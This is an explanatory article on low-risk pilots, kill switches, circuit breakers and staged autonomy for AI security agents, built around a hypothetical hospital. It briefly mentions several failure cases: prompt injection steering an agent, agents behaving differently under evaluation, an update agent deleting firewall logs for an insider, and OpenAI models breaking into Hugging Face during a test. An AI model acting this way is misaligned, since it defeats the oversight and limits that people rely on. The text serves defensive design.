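# Low-risk pilots and failsafes for AI agents, including automatic shutdown after repeated failure

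## What a low-risk pilot and a failsafe are

Low-risk pilots and failsafes both limit the harm an AI agent can do when it makes a mistake. A low-risk pilot is a first deployment whose tasks, permissions, environment and autonomy are narrow enough that a mistake does little harm and staff can undo it. A failsafe moves a system into a chosen safer state when something goes wrong, which for an agent often means a halt. One such failsafe shuts the agent down after it has failed a set number of times. Both ideas are older than AI agents, but they matter more now because organisations let agents disconnect computers, lock accounts and install updates on live networks, where a wrong action can do damage before anyone notices.

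### Agents, harnesses and security agents

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent works in a loop. The model plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result and adjusts the plan, repeating this until the task is done or it needs a person's input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into the model, a harness, the tools and the environment in which they run (*Trustworthy agents in practice*, 2026).

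Anthropic uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails that the model works under, but engineers often use the word more broadly. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) includes the loop itself, the interface to the tools, the code that selects what text the model sees, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds the rules for recovering from failures and for when a run may stop. The broader sense is the useful one for failsafes. A model produces only text, such as a request to disconnect a laptop, and ordinary code in the harness carries out or refuses the request. Unlike a limit in the model's instructions, which works only while the model follows it, a limit in that code holds whatever the model writes.

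Permissions determine which actions the tools will perform. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent may read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. The same model can therefore be harmless in one installation and dangerous in another. For this reason, Liu (2026) argues in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* that institutions should evaluate the model and its harness together.

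A security agent is an AI agent that does defensive security work, such as sorting alerts, isolating computers, disabling accounts or applying patches. The term can be confusing because security professionals have long used "agent" for the conventional protective program on each computer. The *Agent* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms lists both a program that monitors a computer and blocks attacks on it, and software that takes self-directed actions towards a larger goal. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support article from the security company Red Canary, is about the conventional kind, which is more clearly called "endpoint security software". That software monitors one computer and raises alerts, while a security agent reads the alerts from many computers and sends commands back.

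### A hospital with one security agent

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 computers, a security team that works during office hours, and one person on call at night. Endpoint security software raises several hundred alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. The hospital installs a security agent that reads each alert, looks up the computer and its user, and marks the alert as harmless, doubtful or urgent. Its only other power is to isolate a laptop from the network.

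Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, part of the manual for the endpoint security product Defender for Endpoint, describes isolation as disconnecting a device from the network but keeping its link to the Defender service. Staff can then keep monitoring the machine and release it later. The laptop's user loses network access, and a remote attacker can no longer control the laptop or use it to copy data out or reach other machines.

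If the agent isolates a healthy laptop in the payroll office, a clerk loses part of a morning, but on a ward, a nurse may lose access to the medication record in the middle of a drug round. For *Your imaging may be stone-cold normal, but if they look sick*, Thompson, Khalid and colleagues interviewed 12 clinicians in the US and surveyed 303 in the US, Britain and Canada. When systems go down, clinicians fall back on workarounds such as paper charts, which carry their own risks. So a ward can usually carry on without a laptop for a while, but less safely.

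A missed intrusion does no harm at first, but the attacker stays on the laptop, steals passwords, moves to other machines and perhaps encrypts the hospital's files for ransom. Thompson and colleagues note that such attacks and outages have cancelled appointments, delayed critical care and cost individual health systems over $100 million.

It is hard to say in general how long defenders have to stop an attack, but Microsoft published one case in August 2026. An employee of the sales company QNET opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker. Microsoft Defender automatically isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first serious alert. It took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose a response, and 26 to carry it out. Microsoft chose the case, and a single success is weak evidence of how well the feature works overall, but it shows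 why a hospital might not want to wait for the on-call person to find a password. Microsoft also puts the precision of these isolations at 99%, which would mean that about one in every hundred isolated machines was healthy. Precision doesn't count attacks the software never flagged, so the figure covers only one of the hospital's two possible errors, isolating a healthy machine, and not the other, missing an intrusion. Given the same evidence, an agent that isolates machines more readily will miss fewer intrusions but cut more nurses off from their computers.

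### The four limits of a pilot

In a low-risk pilot, the hospital limits four things instead of switching on everything at once. This is in line with official advice to begin with lower-risk uses, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in July.

The first step in a low-risk pilot is choosing the task. The agent might sort one type of alert, such as those about suspicious downloads, while the team continues to read every alert. If the agent wrongly labels an alert harmless, the mistake does little damage because a person still sees the alert.

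The hospital gives the agent an account that can isolate the finance office's 40 laptops, at most two at a time. The account has no access to the other 1,960 computers.

The pilot runs in the finance office because nobody there treats patients and its part of the network has no direct connection to clinical systems.

Autonomy is the share of decisions that the agent carries out without a person. The hospital can start the agent in shadow mode, where it works on real alerts but the harness only records the isolations the agent proposes. Staff compare the record with what they would have done. Next, the agent may isolate a laptop once a person approves, and later it may do so without approval during office hours. Staged deployment means widening the limits in steps like these, with each step conditional on the results of the one before.

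Together, the limits set the blast radius, which is the most damage one failure can do given the agent's permissions and connections. Here it is two finance laptops. If the hospital had given the agent an account with power over all 2,000 computers and merely instructed the model to stay within finance, the blast radius would be 2,000 computers. A security agent reads text that attackers may have written, and that text can carry hidden instructions to the model. This attack, called prompt injection, can override an instruction to stay within finance, but it cannot give the account access that it lacks. Connections can also widen the blast radius. According to Microsoft's manual, isolating a server that hosts virtual machines on the company's Hyper-V software cuts off every one of those machines.

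A low-risk action must also be reversible. An administrator can usually release an isolated laptop with a button. But according to the same manual, devices on networks that route web traffic through a proxy may fail to recover from isolation, and a laptop that sends all its traffic through a virtual private network loses contact with the Defender service, which it needs to receive the release. Someone then has to download a script made for that laptop, which expires after three days, carry it to the machine and, as Red Canary explains, run it there as an administrator. This is a nuisance in a finance office, but it would be an emergency across forty hospital wards at night, and a hospital that relied on a product description calling isolation "reversible" would only discover the problem then. Releasing a laptop also restores only its connection, so it does not undo the effects of a doctor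 having lacked a test result for an hour.

### Fail-closed, fail-open and the states between

"Failsafe" covers designs with opposite priorities. NIST's *fail safe* entry describes a system that shuts down in a way that prevents damage to data, property and life, although the failure may still let an attacker in. Its *fail secure* entry describes a system that keeps its secure state, even though this may harm some resource. Security engineers call roughly the same contrast fail-open and fail-closed. On failure, a fail-open protection lets activity continue unprotected, while a fail-closed one blocks it. For example, an electronic door lock that releases in a power cut fails open, which lets people escape a fire but also lets a thief in.

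The usual advice for ordinary software is to fail closed. STIG Viewer (2019), a site that reproduces US defence security requirements, says software should handle a failure the same way as a refusal, so if the code that checks a user's authority crashes, the user is denied access. The blog post *healthcare fail open vs fail closed* (2013) accepts this as the default in medicine but allows exceptions where denying a service would hurt a patient or member of staff more than a breach would. It requires overwhelming evidence for any exception and gives a natural disaster as an example.

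Suppose the hospital's agent receives an alert about a laptop and loses its connection to the model before reaching a verdict. A fail-closed rule isolates the laptop until a person clears it, while a fail-open rule leaves it connected. If the laptop belongs to the payroll clerk, fail-closed is clearly better. If it is in the emergency department at three in the morning, the same rule may cut staff off from a patient's allergy list because of an alert that was probably harmless.

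The safe state for a laptop depends on who is using it, what it connects to and how many others are failing at the same moment. Having offices fail closed and wards fail open is better than applying either rule everywhere, but it can still choose the wrong state. An attacker on a ward laptop that stays connected may reach the medication system for the whole hospital, in which case failing open harms far more patients than isolating that one laptop would have. In the offices, an outage at the model's provider can leave thirty alerts undecided at once, and a fail-closed rule will disconnect thirty laptops, most or all of them healthy.

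Some designs avoid the choice by restricting only part of what a machine or agent can do. Defender can contain a critical machine, such as a server that checks logins, by blocking only particular ports and directions of traffic, so the machine keeps doing its job. An agent can also lose some of its authority and keep the rest, which is called graceful degradation. (NIST's *fail soft* entry describes something similar, a system that ends only the affected functions, provided that they are non-essential.) In the hospital, an agent that has lost access to patient schedules could keep sorting alerts but lose the power to isolate machines.

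The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from six national cyber agencies, recommends graceful degradation and a default under which an uncertain agent stops and refers the matter to a human reviewer. That default works well for the hospital at 11 a.m., but if the on-call person sleeps through the message at 3 a.m., the agent has failed safe while the hospital is left unprotected against an attacker who is still active. Anyone who calls an agent's halt "safe" should therefore be able to say who takes over its work.

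### Kill switch, automatic stop, circuit breaker, rollback

The words for stopping an agent are easy to mix up. They differ in the trigger and in what remains afterwards.

| Mechanism | What triggers it | State it leaves in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | An authorised person | The agent is off. Isolated laptops stay isolated and new alerts wait for staff. |
| Automatic stop | A stated condition, checked by code outside the model | The same, but no person had to act. A person restarts the agent. |
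| Circuit breaker | Repeated failures | The agent pauses, then gets a limited test. Normal work resumes if the test succeeds. |
| Rollback | Usually a person, sometimes a timer or a monitoring rule | An earlier state returns: a laptop is back online, or an older version of the agent is running. |

A kill switch relies on human judgement, so it can respond to trouble that nobody foresaw, but only once someone notices it. It also has to act on the right component. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that a convincing instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools. A kill switch that cuts off the agent's account is stronger than one that sends the model a message.

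An automatic stop works without anyone awake to trigger it. In the hospital, code in the harness might halt the agent if it tries to isolate more than five laptops in an hour. The drawback is that the rule checks only that condition, so six real infections in an hour would halt the agent just as six mistakes would.

A circuit breaker is a kind of automatic stop, named after the device in a fuse box and based on the same idea, except that it can switch itself back on. This makes it useful for temporary faults, such as an outage at the model's provider. It works much less well when the agent has a wrong belief about what malware looks like, because the agent may pass a small test and then repeat the same error. The number of failures that should trip the breaker needs a separate calculation.

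Unlike the other mechanisms, rollback repairs damage and does not necessarily stop anything. Staff can roll back an action, by releasing a laptop, or roll back the agent, by restoring the last version that behaved well. The automatic release that Microsoft built into Defender's isolation feature is a rollback on a timer. None of the other mechanisms includes a rollback, so halting the agent does not release laptops that are already isolated. It may not prevent further isolations either, because Defender keeps trying for up to three days to isolate a laptop that was offline at the time of the order. A wrong order on Friday evening can take effect when a nurse opens the laptop on Sunday, after someone has switched the agent off.

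### Why a pilot needs a stop

The hospital's agent might mistake a routine software update for malware and isolate a healthy laptop every two minutes. If it could act on the whole hospital and had no automatic stop, it would cut off 30 laptops before somebody noticed an hour later. An automatic stop after ten minutes would limit the number to five. The pilot's cap would limit it to two, however long the fault lasted, but those two clerks' laptops would stay cut off until somebody checked. The hospital wants both a pilot, which limits what a failure can damage, and a stop, which limits how long the failure lasts, because it can misjudge either limit.

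Every agent makes some mistakes on a normal day, and the pilot also records how many. The hospital needs that number to set the threshold for a stop. If it guesses instead and sets the threshold too low, the result is false trips, in which the stop fires even though the agent is working as well as it normally does. In the finance pilot, a false trip means a few hours of manual sorting. Later, when the team relies on the agent and no longer reads every alert, a false trip leaves 2,000 computers with nobody watching the queue.

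## Government guidance on starting with low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. Their central rule is that organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

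Security work does not fit this rule well. A security agent reads logs full of personal data and can use its account to cut people off from computers they need, so a strict reading would rule out most of what the hospital wants its agent to do. But the agencies also describe how to increase an agent's access in phases, and they list controls for high-stakes actions, such as requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval. They say organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The guidance is most sensibly read as advice to start with low-risk tasks and to have evidence for each step beyond them.

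Two weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, summarised the advice in a blog post, *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), which New Business reprinted. The post recommends tightly bounded pilots with clearly defined tasks, and building confidence in the system before expanding its scope. The NCSC also wants organisations to ask whether they need AI at all. If half of the hospital's alerts come from one badly tuned detection rule, an engineer may be able to fix it in an afternoon, which is cheaper and safer than installing an agent to read the alerts.

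The NCSC's other condition is that, before the agent touches real systems, the organisation should settle who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The NCSC adds that these people need the power and the incentive to intervene. For example, an on-call technician who expects a reprimand for halting the agent unnecessarily will probably wait for more evidence.

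### Widening and narrowing an agent's authority

The six agencies recommend staged deployment with "graduated autonomy", in which people keep overseeing the agent as it gains independence. In early phases, the organisation restricts what the agent can do, for example by running it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or giving it an interface with only a few commands. The organisation then uses continuous evaluation to decide whether to expand the agent's scope or, after failures, take back some of its autonomy and access.

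Taking back autonomy is a form of graceful degradation. If the hospital's agent isolates two healthy laptops in a week, the hospital can go back to requiring approval for isolations and let the agent keep sorting alerts while an engineer looks for the cause.

The agencies also want some of these cuts to happen automatically, through what they call trigger-action protocols. The hospital could write a rule that removes the agent's power to isolate machines as soon as it tries to isolate a computer outside the finance office. The agent's account would block that command anyway, but the attempt suggests that the agent has misunderstood its task or that an attacker is steering it. The agent must not be able to restore the power itself, so the agencies advise against letting agents change their own privileges or decide when they need a person's approval.

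Such a rule can fail if the software checks permissions only once, when the agent starts. The agencies describe a customer-support agent that keeps relying on an old "allow" decision after an attacker has taken over one of its components. If a hospital with that design revoked its agent's permission to isolate machines, the agent could still isolate them until the next restart. The agencies recommend checking authority centrally at every request, and a pilot can test this by revoking a permission mid-task.

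An agent's authority can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to avoid friction and reviews its permissions only at the start. Other agents start to trust its output, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool gains the agent's power to approve payments. The same could happen at the hospital if it added ward laptops to the agent's account during a staff shortage and never removed them.

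Trigger rules also respond only to conditions that someone anticipated. Srikumar, who leads Partnership on AI's safety programme, made this point about constraints in general in a July 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, and argued that organisations need monitoring for the failures they cannot predict. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, warns that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent, and that badly calibrated monitoring either overwhelms its operators or misses critical failures.

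On 24 July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate again advised increasing agents' autonomy gradually, only as confidence and assurance measures mature. It also advised having a way to interrupt or halt an agent. The NCSC issued advice in August that included keeping an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine.

### Rating a task by impact, likelihood and reversibility

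To decide what counts as low-risk, the six agencies tell organisations to classify each of an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. They don't provide a scale. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, offers a more concrete scheme with three factors:

- **Stakes** are high if the agent can reach sensitive personal data, alter critical systems or affect someone's health. They are low for scheduling or summarising.
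- **Reversibility** is absent when the agent transfers money, deletes data or sends a message. Work in a test environment is reversible.
- **Affordances** are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools and remembers earlier sessions has more of them than one that follows a fixed workflow.

Partnership on AI uses these factors to decide how much real-time monitoring an agent needs, but they work equally well for deciding how much authority to give it. Its scheme considers affordances, meaning what the agent is able to do, while the agencies consider likelihood. Nobody knows before a pilot how often the agent will fail, but an engineer can identify its affordances from the design, and a hospital can use them to make a rough estimate. The pilot then replaces that estimate with a measured failure rate.

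Partnership on AI also has a category called "conditional reversibility" for actions that go through another company's interface. Isolating a laptop with Microsoft's Defender fits this category, because the command to end the isolation doesn't always reach the laptop.

Suppose the hospital's agent already labels alerts and isolates laptops, and the hospital is considering letting it also disable staff accounts and install patches on servers. The table rates one example of each power, and its last column uses the ladder described below.

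| Task | Impact of a mistake | Likelihood before the pilot | Reversibility | Highest rung for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label an alert | Low while staff read every alert, high once they stop | Moderate, because some alerts are ambiguous | Easy, if anyone notices the wrong label | Unsupervised, for alert types with a long record |
| Isolate a finance laptop | Low: a clerk loses part of a morning | Moderate | Usually a button, sometimes a visit | Alone within limits |
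| Disable a doctor's account | High during a shift | Moderate, because a doctor covering an unfamiliar ward can look like an intruder | Quick to restore, but the patient has already waited | Approval |
| Patch the medication server | High: every ward depends on it | Unknown | Hard, and may require a backup | Advice |

The doctor's account shows why one factor isn't enough. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a cheat sheet for security managers, classes disabling an account as a change that an agent can undo on its own. The agent can restore the account, but a doctor who can't open an allergy list for twenty minutes may already have prescribed without it. Averaging the scores would hide this, because "quick to restore" would offset "high impact". It is safer to let the worse of impact and reversibility set the highest rung the agent can reach, and let likelihood determine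 how much evidence it needs to get there.

The patching row draws on another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. An organisation gives an update agent permission to write almost anywhere on its computers. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The permission that lets the agent install patches also lets it delete evidence. The hospital should therefore rate the task by everything the agent's permission allows, which is another reason to keep its account away from the medication server.

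### A ladder from shadow mode to unsupervised action

The four tasks can start on the same rung and climb to different heights:

1. **Shadow mode.** The harness records what the agent would do, and staff work as before.
2. **Advice.** Staff see the agent's proposal and carry it out themselves if they agree.
3. **Approval.** The agent acts after a named person approves.
4. **Alone within limits.** The agent acts without approval inside set limits, such as two finance laptops at a time, and staff handle everything else.
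5. **Unsupervised.** The agent acts and staff audit its work afterwards.

The upper four rungs follow the levels in the cheat sheet, which also recommends setting autonomy separately for each type of action. The hospital's agent could then label download alerts unsupervised but still need approval to disable an account.

Shadow mode produces the cleanest evidence of the five, provided that staff don't see the agent's answer before they decide. On the advice and approval rungs they do see it, and people tend to trust such proposals too readily. If a tired analyst approves everything, the record shows perfect agreement but provides almost no information about the agent. The cheat sheet recommends having a second person recheck a sample of the approvals.

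Shadow mode misses some problems too, because the agent's actions aren't carried out on the computers. The hospital could confirm from the record that the agent correctly chose to isolate a laptop, without learning that the laptop would have failed to reconnect. It has to test reconnection separately, by isolating and releasing a few spare laptops on each kind of network connection it uses.

### How many clean runs justify a step up

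Suppose the agent has completed n runs in shadow mode without a failure, where a run is one action that staff have checked. If each run has the same unknown chance p of failing, and the runs are independent, the chance of a record this clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

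p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound is 3/300, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on the volume of work. If the agent handles 400 alerts a day and takes five actions on each, such as looking up the user or assigning a label, it takes 2,000 actions a day. A 1% failure rate would mean 20 errors a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to rule out 1%. To rule out more than one error a day, the hospital needs to show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 2,000, which takes 6,000 clean runs.

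At full volume, collecting 6,000 runs in shadow mode takes three days, but checking them would take staff 100 hours at one minute per action. In general, D days at full volume without an error support an upper bound of 3/D errors a day, however many actions the agent takes. Ninety such days therefore support a bound of about one error a month.

The more consequential actions are also rarer, so evidence about them builds up more slowly. If the agent proposes five isolations a day, it needs 60 days to reach 300. Real intrusions are rarer still. Suppose 300 alerts include ten genuine intrusions and the agent labels every alert correctly. The hospital then has 290 clean runs on harmless alerts but only ten on intrusions, which support an upper bound of 26% on the rate of missed intrusions. (The shortcut 3/n gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small n.) An agent that misses one intrusion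 in four could therefore still label all 300 alerts correctly.

The hospital should also fix the number of runs before the test begins. An agent that fails once in 100 runs has only a 5% chance of completing a single test of 300 runs without a failure. But if the hospital restarts the count after every failure until it gets 300 clean runs in a row, the same agent will pass after about 1,940 runs on average, which is less than a day's work at full volume.

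A single failure doesn't have to end the trial, as long as the hospital counts it. One failure in 300 runs gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the failure rate, and the hospital would need roughly 475 runs with one failure to support a rate below 1%. Requiring zero failures would also reject some good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300.

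### Why the bound may not carry over

The calculation assumes that future work resembles the pilot and that the runs are independent. Security alerts are often not independent. If one faulty software update causes 200 of the 300 alerts, an agent that handles the first correctly will probably handle the other 199 correctly. The hospital then has closer to 101 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3%.

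Harder tasks violate the first assumption. An agent that has worked only on finance laptops has no track record with the old software on a scanner or the shared log-ins of an emergency department, however long its record in finance.

An active attacker is a worse problem, because the attacker chooses the input. Perhaps only one file name in a million would trick the agent into labelling malware as harmless, and such a name would almost certainly never appear in a pilot. But an attacker who finds one can use it every time, so the agent would fail in close to 100% of those attacks. Results from ordinary alerts can't put a limit on that failure rate, however many alerts the pilot includes. The hospital has to rely on the limits on the agent's account, which is a reason to keep them after a good trial.

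A model update is harder to notice because the agent keeps its name and permissions. Its track record comes from the old combination of model and harness, and the new combination might handle most alerts better but one kind worse. The cheat sheet therefore advises buyers to find out whether they will know when a tool's model changes, so that they can reassess its autonomy.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that small differences in wording can change test results, that current tests only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. They conclude that these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". This is hard to reconcile with their advice to use continuous evaluation to decide when an agent gets more authority. The best an organisation can do is make its pilot resemble the real job as closely as possible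 and admit what it hasn't tested.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives more specific advice on testing in a paper of 27 May on AI for cyber security. It tells organisations to test a tool in their own environment before production use, with noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity, and to check how defence continues when the tool fails. For the hospital, that suggests a pilot with these parts:

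- Staff plant harmless imitations of real intrusions among the ordinary alerts. They know the correct answer to each one, which also solves a problem with shadow mode: if both the agent and the staff miss a real intrusion, the record counts it as a clean run.
- A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, hides instructions in file names and emails and keeps changing them.
- Staff count failures separately for each type of alert, each action and each part of the hospital.
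- The hospital saves its hardest cases and runs them again whenever the model or harness changes. The agent returns to shadow mode until it passes.
- The team switches the agent off for a day and works without it.

The largest uncertainty in the calculation is the share of intrusions missed. Planting 300 imitation intrusions lowers the upper bound on that share from 26% to 1%, at least for the kinds that staff thought to imitate. The hospital would learn little more from 300 copies of one imitation than from a single copy.

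### The cost of going slowly

All of this takes months, and the Australian Signals Directorate argues in its May paper that attackers don't wait. They use AI to find vulnerabilities sooner and exploit them faster, so defenders get less warning, and people doing security work manually are already struggling with the volume. Some of these tools are cheap and widespread. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch counted 10,848 services running automated attack frameworks, many of which began as legitimate tools for testing defences.

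Requiring approval can therefore cause harm by delaying the response to an intrusion. If Microsoft Defender had waited ten minutes for a person's approval in the QNET case, isolating the computer would have taken about twelve minutes instead of two, and a hospital with one person on call at night may wait much longer. A hospital that requires approval for its agent's actions for six months accepts this delay for every real intrusion in that time. A pilot report that counts only the agent's mistakes leaves out the harm caused by the delay.

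The agencies don't dispute the need for speed. In its May paper, the Australian Signals Directorate accepts autonomous actions if they are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible, and it expects AI to run several incident-response plans in parallel at machine speed while people oversee the high-impact decisions. The directorate also asks that a person approve any "state-changing" action, which includes isolating a laptop. These two pieces of advice are consistent only if approval can be given in advance. The hospital would then approve a category of isolations once, with limits, and the agent wouldn't have to ask about each laptop.

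Finance laptops at night are a good first category for unsupervised isolation. Almost nobody is using them, so a mistaken isolation does little harm until morning, and a person takes longest to respond at night. Staff would notice mistakes more easily during office hours, but that is when the hospital least needs fast automatic isolation. It makes sense to run a short daytime trial and then move to nights, keeping the cap of two laptops.

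The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also argues that defenders can't copy attackers. In its *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, Dave Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's observation that attackers face technical problems and defenders political ones. For example, an attacker whose agent crashes a hospital's server has damaged someone else's property and can try again, but a hospital whose own agent crashes the server has to explain it to patients and staff.

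The third answer is that most defence against fast attacks doesn't require an agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC expects agentic defence to eventually become the best response to automated attack frameworks, but wants organisations to get the basics right first. These frameworks mostly exploit weaknesses such as default passwords, leaked credentials and misconfigured systems. The argument is convincing for attacks from outside, since changing a default password stops fast and slow attackers alike, but less so once an employee has opened a malicious file and let the attacker in. Even then, conventional software such as Defender can isolate a computer automatically, without an agent or a person.

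Slow adoption can still bring benefits. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that two UK government pilots of AI have helped find and patch more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. That figure comes from the government, with no comparison to what staff would have found without AI. But finding vulnerabilities is a task where a person can check the result before anything changes.

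On balance, the agencies have the better argument when an action could hurt patients, but the argument for speed is stronger for narrow, reversible actions when nobody is available to approve them. A hospital that is equally cautious about both will lose a lot of protection to avoid inconveniencing a few clerks.

### The missing numbers

None of the agencies' documents from May and July 2026 gives a number of failures after which an agent should lose authority, a minimum length for a pilot, or a failure rate the agent must stay below before promotion. The six agencies say autonomy should shrink "in response to failures" but not after how many. The NCSC tells organisations to build confidence but doesn't define how much is enough.

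Australia's standard for government agencies comes closer to a formal gate. On 4 June, the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addition to its technical standard for AI that bars agencies from going beyond early design or experimental stages until they have confirmed that their data quality, governance and security suit the agent's level of autonomy. Its design criteria also require automatic rollbacks and minimum technical requirements for kill switches, but each agency decides what those requirements are.

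The cheat sheet suggests reconsidering an agent's autonomy if, for example, people undo two of its actions in a quarter. Two reversals in 90 days are about 0.4% of the actions of an agent that isolates five laptops a day, but only about 0.001% for one that takes 2,000 actions a day, so even an excellent agent at that volume would trigger a review almost every quarter. The cheat sheet also suggests an expiry date for each autonomy level, after which the agent needs approval again unless the accountable person renews the level. That rule works at any volume, and it applies even if a hospital forgets to review the agent.

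Governments have good reason not to publish a single threshold, since no one figure could suit both a payroll laptop and a medication server. But they could have required each organisation to write down its own figures before the pilot starts. Without that, a manager who has already paid for the agent can cite almost any record as grounds for confidence. The hospital could set out its figures in a few lines. The agent could isolate machines without approval once it had missed no more than one of 300 planted intrusions and proposed no more than one wrong isolation in 60 days. It would need approval again after two wrong isolations in a month, and a fresh trial after every model update.

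## Trials of agents in network operations and cyber defence

Several organisations have published accounts of agents working on real or realistic networks. Most of the accounts describe the agents' limits in some detail but give few numbers, and most of the numbers come from the organisation that built or runs the agents.

### Repairing a cloud network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair routers, switches, load balancers and firewalls in a cloud network with millions of customers. Malik works at Microsoft Azure Networking but says only that the network belongs to a major cloud provider. Repairing a router isn't security work, but a wrong repair, like wrongly isolating a laptop, can cut off something people are using.

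Four agents share the work. An intake agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system may handle it. A planning agent picks the most likely cause and writes a plan, including conditions for success and for giving up. An execution agent carries out the plan, and a verification agent checks the result.

Before a planned repair begins, fixed checks outside the model estimate the damage it could cause if it failed. They determine which services and customers would be affected, whether enough spare equipment exists to cover for the device, and whether other repairs in progress would make the damage worse. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the system blocks the repair and hands the incident to an engineer. The system also limits how often the agents act and how many devices they can affect at once.

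The check for spare equipment would be useful in a hospital because a cap of two laptops doesn't account for how many others still work. Isolating one of ten working laptops on a ward is a nuisance, but isolating the last one may leave nurses without the medication record.

The system saves a device's configuration before changing it. If the verification agent finds that the repair failed, or if measurements of the network's health fall too far, the system restores the old configuration without waiting for a person. The health measurements are the stronger safeguard, because the verification agent compares the device with the outcome the plan predicted. A plan that misdiagnoses the fault may also predict the wrong outcome and pass the check.

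Malik reports that, after several months of gradual deployment, the agents resolved over 90% of incidents of well-understood kinds. Repairs took minutes instead of hours. The agents acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers, and no action exceeded its predicted blast radius.

Malik doesn't give the number of incidents, the exact length of the deployment or any outside verification, which makes these results hard to interpret. An error rate just under 5% could mean one unnecessary change a week or 50 a day, and a record with no visible harm is much stronger evidence after 300,000 repairs than after 300. The time saved is also uncertain, because the agents handle familiar faults and engineers get the strange ones. The agents would look faster than the average human repair even if they were no faster than engineers on the same fault.

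### A fixed catalogue of approved actions

In Malik's system, the agents write a plan, which then has to pass checks. A stricter design limits the agent to a fixed list of actions that people have approved in advance, and ordinary code rejects anything else. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) write that a defender has to decide which of the model's outputs may change a system, which to reject, and how to record failures.

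The hospital could use a catalogue to put advance approval into practice. The first version could have two entries, isolating a finance laptop and releasing it, each with its own limits.

Horizon3 (2026) announced in May that it had validated this design on 161 organisations in 25 industries. The company sells NodeZero, a product that attacks its customers' networks to find weaknesses and can now also adjust their security settings. According to the announcement, the design cut attackers' expected success by 59%, and the agents never went outside the catalogue in more than 420 deployments.

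The paper behind this claim, *Stable Agentic Control* (2026), by Kerri Prinos, Lilianne Brush and colleagues including Horizon3's chief executive, mainly uses 282 attack graphs from real companies. This is more limited than agents defending 161 organisations, which the claim seems to describe. An attack graph maps the steps by which an intruder could get from one machine to another. The agent chooses security settings, and a program works out the attacker's best reply. The attacker's expected payoff after that reply is called the game value, so a lower game value means a better defence.

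The 59% is a reduction in game value compared with a "greedy" program, which always makes the single change that helps most at that moment. A small invented example shows how an agent could beat such a program. Suppose an attacker has three routes to the patient database, worth 10, 10 and 4 points, and will take the best one available. The defender may make two changes from these three:

- Setting A closes the first route.
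- Setting B closes the second route.
- Setting C makes every route slightly harder and takes one point off each.

A alone leaves the second route at 10, and B alone leaves the first at 10, so the greedy program starts with C, which lowers the game value to 9. Adding A or B then doesn't help, because the other route is still open at 9. An agent that looks two steps ahead chooses A and B and lowers the value to 4, which is 56% below the greedy program's result.

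The 59% comes from 40 runs of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, on paired records of attacks and defences. It is not a count of attacks stopped at the 161 organisations. All 40 runs ended with the same game value, although the researchers varied the model's randomness. This is good evidence that the agent is consistent, but little evidence about how it would perform on a different problem, because every run solved the same one.

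Because the software enforces the catalogue, the absence of off-catalogue actions is useful evidence that the filter worked, but it doesn't show that the agent chose well. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also stayed within the catalogue over 40 runs and ended with worse defences. A catalogue doesn't prevent misuse of its own entries. "Isolate a finance laptop" is a reasonable entry, but an agent could use it 40 times in a row, so the hospital still needs its cap of two.

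### The catalogue meets real security software

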